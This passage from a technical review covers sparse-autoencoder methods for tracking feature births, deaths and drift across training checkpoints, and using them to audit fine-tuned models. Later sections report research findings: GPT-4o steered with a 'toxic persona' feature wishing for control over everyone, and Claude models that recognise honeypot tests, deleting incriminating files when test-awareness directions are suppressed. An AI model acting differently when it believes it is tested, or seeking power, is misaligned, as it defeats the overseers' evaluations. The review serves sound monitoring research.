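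The activity threshold matters as much. Stecher and colleagues require a feature to be active on 0.5% of their 20,000 tokens, while Järve and colleagues require only 0.1% of test samples, so a feature active on 0.3% would be dead in the first study and alive in the second. Under the stricter rule, a feature that drops from 101 active tokens to 99 counts as dead. Using two thresholds would avoid most of these deaths. For example, a feature could count as born at 100 active tokens and as dead only below 20.

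In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop to zero on a token even though its own value hasn't changed. With $K = 32$, this happens to the feature with the 32nd-largest value if another feature overtakes it. A team can check for this by looking at the values before the SAE discards all but the 32 largest.

Crosscoders also need a threshold, on the decoder norm. A feature's code and decoder norms can be rescaled against each other, so only the shape of the norm's curve over training is meaningful. He and colleagues therefore divide each curve by its maximum before classifying the feature. This makes sense for a finished run, but during a run the maximum isn't yet known, so a feature's birth date would have to be revised as its norm grew.

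### A worked merge

One-to-one matching can't represent a merge, so the team has to look for merges separately. Suppose that in a sample of 20,000 tokens, old feature A1 is active on 400 and A2 on 300, with no overlap. New feature B is active on 680 tokens, including 390 of A1's and 285 of A2's. The containment of A1 in B is the share of A1's tokens on which B is also active:

$$\frac{|A_1 \cap B|}{|A_1|} = \frac{390}{400} = 0.975, \qquad \frac{|A_2 \cap B|}{|A_2|} = \frac{285}{300} = 0.95$$

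B is active on 3.4% of the tokens in the whole sample, so by chance it would cover only 3.4% of either feature's tokens.

The correlations are much less clear. If each profile is treated as on or off, the Pearson correlation is 0.74 for A1 and B, and 0.62 for A2 and B. A one-to-one algorithm therefore pairs A1 with B and reports A2 as dead, although B covers 95% of A2's tokens. With Horn and Elliott's threshold of 0.8, neither pair would count as a match, and the team would report two deaths and a birth.

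If A1 and A2 are treated as a single feature, it is active on 700 tokens, B shares 675 of them, and the correlation with B rises to 0.98. A team might report a merge when at least two old features each have a containment of 0.9 or more in the same new feature and together account for at least 90% of its tokens. A1 and A2 together account for 675 of B's 680 tokens, or 99%. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and a team could set them by counting how many "merges" they produce between two seeds at one checkpoint.

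The second half of the rule is necessary because containment alone is easy to satisfy. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a GPT-2 feature that was active on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning. Most of the interpretable features they checked against it appeared to be contained in it. Such a feature would be active on about 4,000 tokens in a sample of 20,000, so A1 and A2 could account for at most 17.5% of its activity and the rule would reject the merge.

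Weak activations cause similar errors. Cao and colleagues found a feature for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that seemed to contain a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because the time feature was very weakly active on those two words. They therefore train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the narrower feature is active, and require both features' decoder directions to be among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe. For a merge, the team could train one probe on A1's tokens and another on A2's, using the new checkpoint's activations, and check whether B's decoder direction aligns well with both probes.

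Even a merge that passes these tests may reflect a change in the SAE's dictionary rather than in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that SAEs allowed too few active features tend to mix correlated ones together. If the swap test shows that B is already active on the same 675 tokens at the old checkpoint, and that the old SAE still finds separate A1 and A2 features at the new checkpoint, the model probably hasn't merged them.

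### Splits and absorption

A split is a merge in reverse, so the same calculation detects it with the old and new features exchanged. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) writes it in terms of sets. If the broad feature is active on the inputs $\theta$ and the narrow ones on $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$, then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \quad (j \ne l)$$

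In that paper, though, the broad feature comes from a small SAE and the narrow ones from a larger SAE trained on the same model, so nothing in the model itself has split.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found splits like this in public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE divided the concept "starts with L" between a feature for lower-case and a feature for capital letters. They trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, so a team should keep both the dictionary size and the number of active features fixed throughout a run. The team could also use the same test, with an old feature's active tokens as the labels and the new SAE's features as the predictors.

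Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature survives but stops responding to some of its cases. One of the Gemma SAEs had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A feature for the various forms of "short" was active instead, and it also represented the first letter. It aligned only about a fifth as closely with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from the "short" feature, deleting the feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

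The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Reconstructing the token "short" with two separate features requires activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In a TopK SAE, using one feature instead of two frees one of the $K$ places for another feature. In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

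*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". On this account, absorption is part of the best solution to the SAE's training problem, so we shouldn't expect longer training to remove it.

Absorption can make a feature appear to die between checkpoints with no visible cause. Suppose a general feature is active on 1,000 of 20,000 tokens, and by the next checkpoint 16 features for particular words have absorbed 50 tokens each, leaving it with 200. The on/off correlation between its old and new profiles is 0.44, so it counts as dead at a cut-off of 0.5. Each word feature is active on only 0.25% of tokens, which is below the activity threshold that Stecher and colleagues use, so none counts as a birth and no split is visible.

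A real change in the model can also make an unchanged feature appear to change in the SAE's dictionary. If the model learns a specific feature for French contracts, that feature may absorb part of the SAE's general feature for French legal prose. The general feature then looks narrower, although the model still uses it as before. To check for this, the team could train a linear probe at each checkpoint to recognise the tokens on which the old general feature was active. If the probe works equally well at both checkpoints, the information is still there. This doesn't show that the model uses it, since probes can also find information that the model doesn't use.

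Some SAE designs reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation separately, which forces the earliest features to remain general. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, this lowered the absorption rate for first letters in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but also reduced variance explained by two percentage points. In a larger benchmark, absorption worsened as the dictionary grew in every design except Matryoshka SAEs. These results cover only first letters, but a team that expects to count feature deaths has good reason to try Matryoshka SAEs.

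### Drift in direction and drift in response

A matched feature may still have changed. Under the circularity rule, a team has to match features by activation profile to measure drift in direction, and match them again by direction to measure drift in response. A feature that changes in both respects between two checkpoints will fail both matchings and look as if one feature died and another was born, which is another reason to save checkpoints close together.

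Containment can describe how a feature's response has drifted. A feature has narrowed if nearly all the tokens it activates on now are ones it activated on before, but it has lost many of its earlier tokens. It has broadened if it has kept nearly all its earlier tokens and added many others. If containment is low in both directions, the feature has moved to different text, as SAE-Track's "firm" feature partly did.

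Drift in direction needs a correction for any rotation shared by the whole activation space, and what remains may or may not matter to the model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* distinguishes two ways in which it can matter. In the first, the feature's vector shrinks or turns towards other features, so that it becomes harder to read. The paper measures this by the feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

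where $\phi_i$ is the vector for feature $i$ and the sum includes $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, whatever its length. If it has one neighbour, of equal length and with a cosine of 0.5, its capacity is $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. If the feature then fades to half its length while the neighbour stays the same, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers can't recover what is lost in this way.

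In the second, the feature keeps its capacity but the later layers no longer read it correctly, because they haven't adjusted to its new direction or strength. Adjusting them would repair the damage. He and colleagues give an exact version of this distinction for the model's last step, in which the score of a token is the product of the final activation $h$ and the token's row $w$ of the output matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

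$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

The first term is the effect of a change in the activation, the second is the effect of a change in how the model uses it, and the third arises when both change. The second term accounts for the change in the "The keys to the cabinet" example.

### Does fine-tuning mostly repurpose old features?

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning rarely creates features, at least in chat training. If so, a monitor should pay more attention to feature drift than to births. The paper defines feature drift as changes in when and how strongly existing features are active.

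They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained share of variance rose by about 5% when they switched from ordinary text to chat text, and by another 2–3% when they switched to the chat model, so the SAEs still fitted fairly well. But on tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the overlap between their sets of active features (features in both sets divided by features in either) was only 0.1 to 0.5.

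This overlap is hard to interpret without a noise level. Choosing tokens on which the activations differ makes it likely that the features differ too, and there is no control for how much overlap a random disturbance of the same size would leave. The reconstruction test on these tokens has a similar weakness. Galichin and colleagues compare the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations, and find a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7. But the squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 is already 20% of their squared length, so a reasonably good SAE should have the smaller error.

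Their case study of refusal is more informative. In Gemma-2-2B, they took the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction that controls refusal. They then listed the 64 features of the base SAE that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were on both lists.

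| | 64 features chosen in the chat model | 64 features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of their best combination with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing that combination | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

So directions already in the base model's dictionary are enough to switch refusal off, and to switch it on about half the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reused existing directions. The small overlap between the lists is weaker evidence, because the two models were given differently formatted prompts. The comparison also favoured the chat model's features, because they and the target direction both came from the chat model's activations.

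The result doesn't rule out new features. A cosine of 0.51 means the best combination of 64 old features accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. A frozen dictionary can't show whether the rest is new. Using a crosscoder on the same family of model, Minder and colleagues found features for several kinds of refusal that were specific to the chat version. Both findings could be right if chat training strengthened old features and added some new ones.

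*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders, which can detect new features and so give stronger evidence here. It reached a conclusion close to that of Galichin and colleagues: fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed features that the base model already had, and suppressed some that only the base model used. This result and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o suggest that drift in existing features is a more likely sign of trouble during fine-tuning than the birth of new ones, although a team would be unwise to stop looking for births.

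### A life history of features in Pythia

Pre-training is different because it starts from a random model and nearly every feature has to form at some point. Stecher and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to track feature births and deaths during pre-training with separate dictionaries. They used seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000), matched features by activation profile with the Hungarian algorithm, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

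Births, deaths and other changes reportedly happened about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Such a figure comes from counts like those reported for births in Pythia-160M, where each birth counts once for every token on which the new feature is active, so features active on more tokens weigh more.

| Steps | Pairs of checkpoints compared | Births | Births per step | Births per comparison |
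|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 | 1,288,000 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 17 | 154,000 |
| 10,000–143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 0.7 | 23,000 |

Births per step fell about 75-fold from the first row to the second, and the same calculation for Pythia-410M gives 44-fold. But the second gap between checkpoints is nine times as long as the first, so the rate per step would fall 9-fold even if every comparison produced the same number of false births from seed noise. Births per comparison, which don't have this problem, fell about 8-fold. The early burst is therefore real but smaller than the 75-fold figure suggests. The crosscoder studies of Pythia also place a major reorganisation around step 1,000.

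Stecher and colleagues then picked out the persistent features, those present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were already present at step 1,000, when the model still predicted text badly. They also report that every feature present at all six checkpoints dated from step 1,000, but this must be true because step 1,000 is one of the six. Even the four-checkpoint rule excludes any feature born after step 40,000.

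### Could seed noise produce the same survivors?

Broad features lasted much longer than narrow ones. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features of Pythia-160M at step 1,000 by entropy, a measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens. Of the quarter with the highest entropy, 43% survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the lowest. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%.

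Seed noise would give the same pattern, since rare features are also the ones that dictionaries fail to find again. To survive from step 1,000 to the end, a feature needs five successful matches in a row. If narrow features had a 36% chance of being matched each time and broad ones an 84.5% chance, and the matches were independent, then

$$0.36^5 \approx 0.006, \qquad 0.845^5 \approx 0.43$$

So these match rates would produce both survival figures even if the model never changed. Neither rate is implausible, because Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and the SAEs in this study had very little training. Each was trained for 4,000 steps with batches of 64, which is at most 256,000 activations. For the smaller model, whose SAEs had 49,152 features, that is about five activations per feature. Ghosh and colleagues found poor agreement even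 at 5 million tokens.

The study's controls don't exclude this explanation. Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%, and at least 70% of them were broad from birth in every repeat. But noise can also produce similar numbers each time, and two runs could each find about 50 persistent features without finding the same ones. The study lacks the usual seed comparison at a single checkpoint, with the match rate reported for each quarter of the entropy ranking. If narrow features matched 90% of the time in that comparison, their disappearance during training would be real.

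The survival figures also don't match the count of persistent features. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, so 43% of the top quarter is about 340 features, but only 37 were present at all six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues mention in one place that persistent features must also be "root-level", meaning that each contains the activity of at least ten narrower features. That might explain the difference, and if so, the 51 were selected from several hundred survivors.

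The objection that Cao and colleagues raise can also be made against these containment links. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M were linked, directly or through other features, to a persistent feature. But two linked features shared on average only 6% of their eight most activating tokens. For example, a feature for sentence openers such as "Although" and "Despite" was counted as containing one whose top tokens include "crime", "brew" and "crowned". Stecher and colleagues interpret this as one feature predicting the context of another. The links could also arise because broad features are active alongside almost any other feature, although Stecher and colleagues did require linked features to be active together at least twice as often as expected by chance.

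### Response before direction

The persistent features are also the ones whose responses had largely settled by step 1,000, before their directions did. Matching by activation profile favours this result but doesn't guarantee it. Five links with correlations of 0.5 could connect two profiles with almost nothing in common, so the strong correlation that Stecher and colleagues found between the first and last profiles isn't guaranteed by the matching. SAE-Track also found that responses settled before directions, without matching by activation profile.

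Stecher and colleagues tested how much the change in direction matters by giving the persistent features of the finished Pythia-160M their decoder directions from step 1,000. This raised the prediction loss, which was about 2.9 nats at the end of training, by 0.96 nats. Removing the features altogether raised it by 0.90 nats, so using the old directions was no better than removing the features. A direction found early in training may therefore not work for steering a late checkpoint.

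They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, their classifier ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. It was less useful in practice than that figure suggests, because only 4 of the 37 features it rated most likely to persist did so. That is still about nine times the rate expected by chance.

### What the persistent features do

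To measure the importance of the persistent features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from four layers and recorded how far the loss rose above the loss with SAE reconstructions. They did the same with two comparison groups of similar size. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
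| Equally general features that did not persist | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features that contain no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, removing the persistent features clearly did more damage than removing either comparison group. In Pythia-160M, the interval for persistent features overlaps with the interval for general features that did not persist, so the effect of persistence is uncertain. Stecher and colleagues emphasise a 91-fold gap between the first and last rows for Pythia-160M, but the smaller value can't be distinguished from zero, so the ratio means little. In Pythia-410M, removing the most specific features did more damage than removing general ones that hadn't persisted, which doesn't fit their account of specific features as a near-zero baseline. The paper also describes the removal in two ways, as setting the features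 to zero and as replacing them with their average. These can have quite different effects on features that are active much of the time.

The most important result for monitoring is in the appendix, where a language model wrote short descriptions of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M and rated its confidence in each. Removing the 32 features with medium- or high-confidence descriptions raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats. These 19 mostly respond to stray pieces of encoding, such as the symbol that replaces an unreadable character, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and separators in web pages. The interval for that second increase is very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55, but the contrast suggests that someone selecting persistent features with a clear meaning would have picked those that contributed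 least to predicting ordinary text.

### The collapse of layer 11

None of the 51 persistent features was in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the model's last layer. Something happened there between steps 80,000 and 120,000:

| Step | Active features | Average activation length | Largest entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 578 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 |
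| 143,000 | 37 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 |

The last three columns come directly from the model's activations, without an SAE, so the change is in the model. The activations went from spanning about 84 dimensions to about 13, and lost the few very large entries that transformers usually have. The other layers showed no such break, and neither did the last layer that Stecher and colleagues examined in Pythia-410M.

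The SAE had stopped working, so an event counter's report of more than 570 feature deaths would have been misleading. The remaining 37 features were active on every token, and replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions did more harm than replacing them with a constant average. Ten times as much SAE training raised the number of active features only to 38. The concepts behind the lost features may have vanished from the layer, or the SAE may no longer have been able to separate them, and counting deaths can't show which happened. A team could avoid the confusion by calculating the length, largest entry and effective rank of the activations at every checkpoint, which takes almost no compute, and by not counting events in any layer where these values jump.

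The loss on held-out text kept falling throughout the collapse. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the event is invisible to overall measures of behaviour, but earlier work gives a reason to doubt this. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate activations late in pre-training. It traces the problem to the output matrix, which has to produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a vector that is too small. This fits the collapse, which occurred in Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions, rather than Pythia-410M, with 1,024. Godey and colleagues also found that the degeneration lowers performance on evaluations, so a team that ran benchmarks at each checkpoint might have noticed a problem.

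## Testing whether a changed feature drives behaviour

After a team removes dictionary artifacts, thousands of changed features may remain, and most will be unrelated to the behaviour it is worried about. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and examined the 200 features that had risen most. Most of these related to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. To find the relevant features, a team can rank them by how much they changed, estimate how strongly each one affects the output, and read the text that activates it most. It can then alter a candidate feature inside the running model and see whether the behaviour changes.

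### Ranking and attribution

The simplest ranking, as in Fixed-SAE Track, uses $\Delta_j$, the change in feature $j$'s average value over a chosen set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters because a feature can only show a change on text that activates it. In their study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used 44 questions likely to draw out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A team looking for an unforeseen behaviour wouldn't know which questions to ask, so Wang and colleagues also tried the ranking with only examples from the fine-tuning data, which any team has. The four features with the strongest effect on misalignment still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, but two of the other six they focused on fell outside the top 1,000.

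Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original also picks up changes that any fine-tuning on the same subject would cause. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second copy of each model on good advice in the same field and compared the two copies. This removes features that rise only because the model was trained on a lot of medical text. A team monitoring a real run would need a harmless run of the same kind for comparison, which may be expensive.

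The size of a feature's change is a poor guide to its importance. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they rose, none of the nine ranked above the "toxic persona" feature made their final list of ten, and six that did ranked between 249th and 573rd. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank and its effect on behaviour. Ranking can shorten the list of features to test, but a team that tested only the top 20 could easily miss the important ones.

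Attribution takes account of how sensitive the output is to each feature. The team chooses a measure $m$ of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a safe one, and calculates its gradient with respect to the activation $x$. The estimated effect of the change in feature $j$ is then

$$\Delta m_j \approx \Delta_j\,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

Suppose feature A has risen by 5 and each unit adds 0.01 to $m$, while feature B has risen by 0.5 and each unit adds 1. B then contributes 0.5 to $m$ and A only 0.05, even though A has changed ten times as much. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature, so attribution takes little more compute than running the prompts.

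The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. If the model is already almost certain to give the harmful answer, the slope is close to zero and the feature responsible gets a low score. The relative indirect effects for Pythia reduce this error by averaging gradients at several points. Wang and colleagues skipped attribution and intervened directly on 1,000 features, which meant generating at least 44,000 answers.

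### Steering and ablation

There are two basic interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation, and ablation removes whatever the feature was contributing:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,d_j, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_j\,d_j$$

If steering the original model with the feature produces the new behaviour, the feature is *sufficient* for it, at least at that strength. If ablating the feature in the changed model stops the behaviour, the feature is *necessary*. Neither result implies the other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that made the model assert American superiority when they added it, but steering in the opposite direction had no interpretable effect.

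Many studies test necessity by steering with a negative $\alpha$, which differs slightly from ablation. If a feature has a value of 2, subtracting 5 times its direction changes the value to −3, whereas ablation would set it to 0. The model may then behave well because steering has pushed it into some opposite state. A direction that suppresses a behaviour need not be the one that produced it. Vetter and colleagues, for example, could also suppress misalignment by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened. Adding a feature for the model's claims to be an assistant lowered the misalignment rate of a Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

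Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction can disrupt it, and a judge may grade some of the resulting answers as harmful. To measure how often this happens, the team repeats the experiment with random control directions of the same length that have no known connection with the behaviour. These preferably come from the same dictionary, since a direction the model never uses might have little effect.

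Vetter and colleagues used an even stricter control, drawing 50 random features for each of three models from the same list of 200 that had risen most. For every feature they took the highest misalignment rate that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Features chosen by description | Random features from the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
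| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The extra steering strengths tried on promising features slightly favour the first column, but they are unlikely to account for a gap this large. The averages are low because most of the chosen features failed too. Over all four models, only 25 of 126 (20%) produced misalignment.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues first steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tested each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. They then used each feature at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

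The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. When asked for one wish, GPT-4o with this feature added wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering against the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. The features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a satire feature did increase them.

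Picking the ten best of 1,000 features somewhat exaggerates their effects, because some will have scored well by luck. The negative steering is a useful check because it used different models and tested for the opposite result. It is less clear whether fine-tuning moves the activations nearly as far as steering did. A more realistic test of sufficiency would add only as much of each feature as fine-tuning did.

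In another experiment, they added the toxic persona direction to the original model and measured its loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Strengthening this feature therefore helps the model predict incorrect advice, so gradient descent on such advice would tend to strengthen it. This is good evidence that the feature is part of how the misalignment arises.

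The procedure also works on other models. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found a feature for "evil" or uncensored personas that raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But the features that best produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in the fine-tuned versions, so here too a feature could be sufficient for misalignment without being necessary for it.

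### Does the feature rise before behaviour changes?

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, or 75% of the code was insecure. At 5% bad data (300 examples), the misalignment score was still 0%, but the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially.

This is encouraging, but each dose was tested on a separate model at the end of its training, so the experiment doesn't show how many steps of warning the feature would have given in a single run. The score of 0% also doesn't rule out rare misalignment. If none of 1,000 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and the feature may have risen because the model had begun to misbehave very occasionally.

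A broader set of behavioural tests might also have caught the change sooner. As the share of insecure code increased, the model's tendency to write insecure code rose before the other bad behaviours did. In a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking, the toxic persona feature was more active although the main misalignment score was zero. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning, but their tests of deception and sabotage had already detected a change. The result therefore shows only that the feature was more sensitive than the main misalignment test.

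The feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the main comparison, but many of the same models had been used to select it. It also hardly rose when fine-tuning on human-written data made some models give misaligned answers, usually along with incoherent ones. When a misaligned model was retrained on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level. Someone monitoring the feature could interpret this as a hidden remaining risk or as a false alarm.

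Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew what behaviour to look for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief.

### Feature comparisons in system cards

Anthropic has applied a similar procedure to much longer post-training and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes what the company believed was the first such audit before the release of a frontier model. The researchers trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint, checked that it fitted the others, and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model.

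Many of the features that rose most were mundane. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all of the top ten concerned chat formatting. On the four tests of misaligned behaviour, the lists included features for word fragments and for colons after field names in data files, but also several for fake or fictional content. "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of these tests, and "machine-generated text" on a third. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had become more sensitive to the tests' artificiality, which was consistent with the model mentioning more often that it was being tested.

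To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions by negative steering. Four were features that had risen, six were other related features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The honeypots in the table are invented situations where the model could gain something by misbehaving.

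| Test | Answers mentioning a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering with ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so the highest rates are unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general. The evidence is much weaker for directions that produced only one or two misaligned actions in 100 prompts. Even the highest rate under steering was below the earlier Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%, so test awareness explains at most part of the improvement between the two models.

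The increase may also have occurred because suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made the model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it suspected a test. The feature also promotes the word "fraud", and several of the honeypots invite the model to cover up misconduct. Anthropic says it can't rule out this kind of mixture. The prompt pairs are better evidence because they don't mention good or bad behaviour, and suppressing one of them led the model to delete incriminating files that it otherwise refused to touch.

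The researchers also looked for a link without steering. They tested whether the four features that had risen could predict which of 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. The features probably have a small influence on the model's ordinary behaviour.

Anthropic repeated the comparison for its next models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that a feature for narrative storytelling ranked second among those that rose on a blackmail test, while features for harmful content fell. The card suggests that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as stories, but says the significance of these trends is unclear. Suppressing the storytelling feature during the blackmail test would be a direct way to check this explanation. Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set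 of features on samples from reinforcement learning and saw no substantial rise in those for deception or test awareness.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the comparison found nothing particularly concerning. Many of the changes matched the aims of training, such as more attention to factual accuracy. The suppression experiments now used directions from prompt pairs instead of SAE features, so they did not test the features the comparison had found. Suppressing one of the four directions made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse. Scores on tests for research sabotage, blackmail and financial crime stayed near zero.

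Later cards also use interpretability, but not always to compare checkpoints. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic monitored features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, deception and distress. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal signs that the model recognises some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Monitoring chosen concepts takes less work than reading long lists of changed features, but it gives up the main advantage of an open-ended comparison, the chance to find something nobody had thought to look for.

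### How far to trust a feature's label

There are thousands of features to describe, so researchers usually have a language model read the examples that activate each feature most strongly and write a short label. A label can sound convincing even if the feature means little. For example, SAEs trained on models with random weights still get high interpretability scores.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample of its activity. During the post-training of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic noticed a sharp rise in the activity of a feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful". The feature was active on tool calls, formatting, seemingly random parts of images and some words of the model's self-introduction. Another feature, labelled "fraud/deception", was active during role-play, so an alarm based on that label could be triggered falsely whenever a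 user asked for a story with a villain.

One way to check a feature's label is to collect several kinds of evidence for it, as Wang and colleagues did for the toxic persona feature. In pre-training text, the feature responded most strongly to passages that were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, its strongest examples were mostly attempts to break the model's safety rules. Steering with the feature produced answers in the style of a comic villain. They also tested a prediction that would be unlikely to hold if the label were wrong, that the feature should respond most to prompts that give the model a new, lawless persona. The feature responded more strongly to a prompt of this kind than to a harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than to other attempts to break the rules 93% of the time.

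Labels can be useful on average even if many are wrong. Vetter and colleagues compared chosen and random features from the same list. The two groups differed mainly in their descriptions. The chosen features were 20.6 percentage points more likely to reach a misalignment rate of 5%. Some of this advantage may come from a preference for features that had risen in more than one field of advice.

Selecting features by label can still miss important ones. Two of Wang and colleagues' ten features are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which few people would suspect. They found these features because they steered first and read the labels afterwards. Vetter and colleagues chose which features to steer by reading their descriptions, and acknowledge that they may have overlooked features whose descriptions were not obviously related to misalignment. A team with enough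 compute should therefore steer with every feature that has changed substantially, and use the labels to interpret the results.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging too many. Their crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model, so in artificial data it finds more of the features that only one model has, but usually with more false positives. That tradeoff seems sensible if the team then tests the features it finds, but much less so if it relies on their labels as the final check.

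### Features that matter only together

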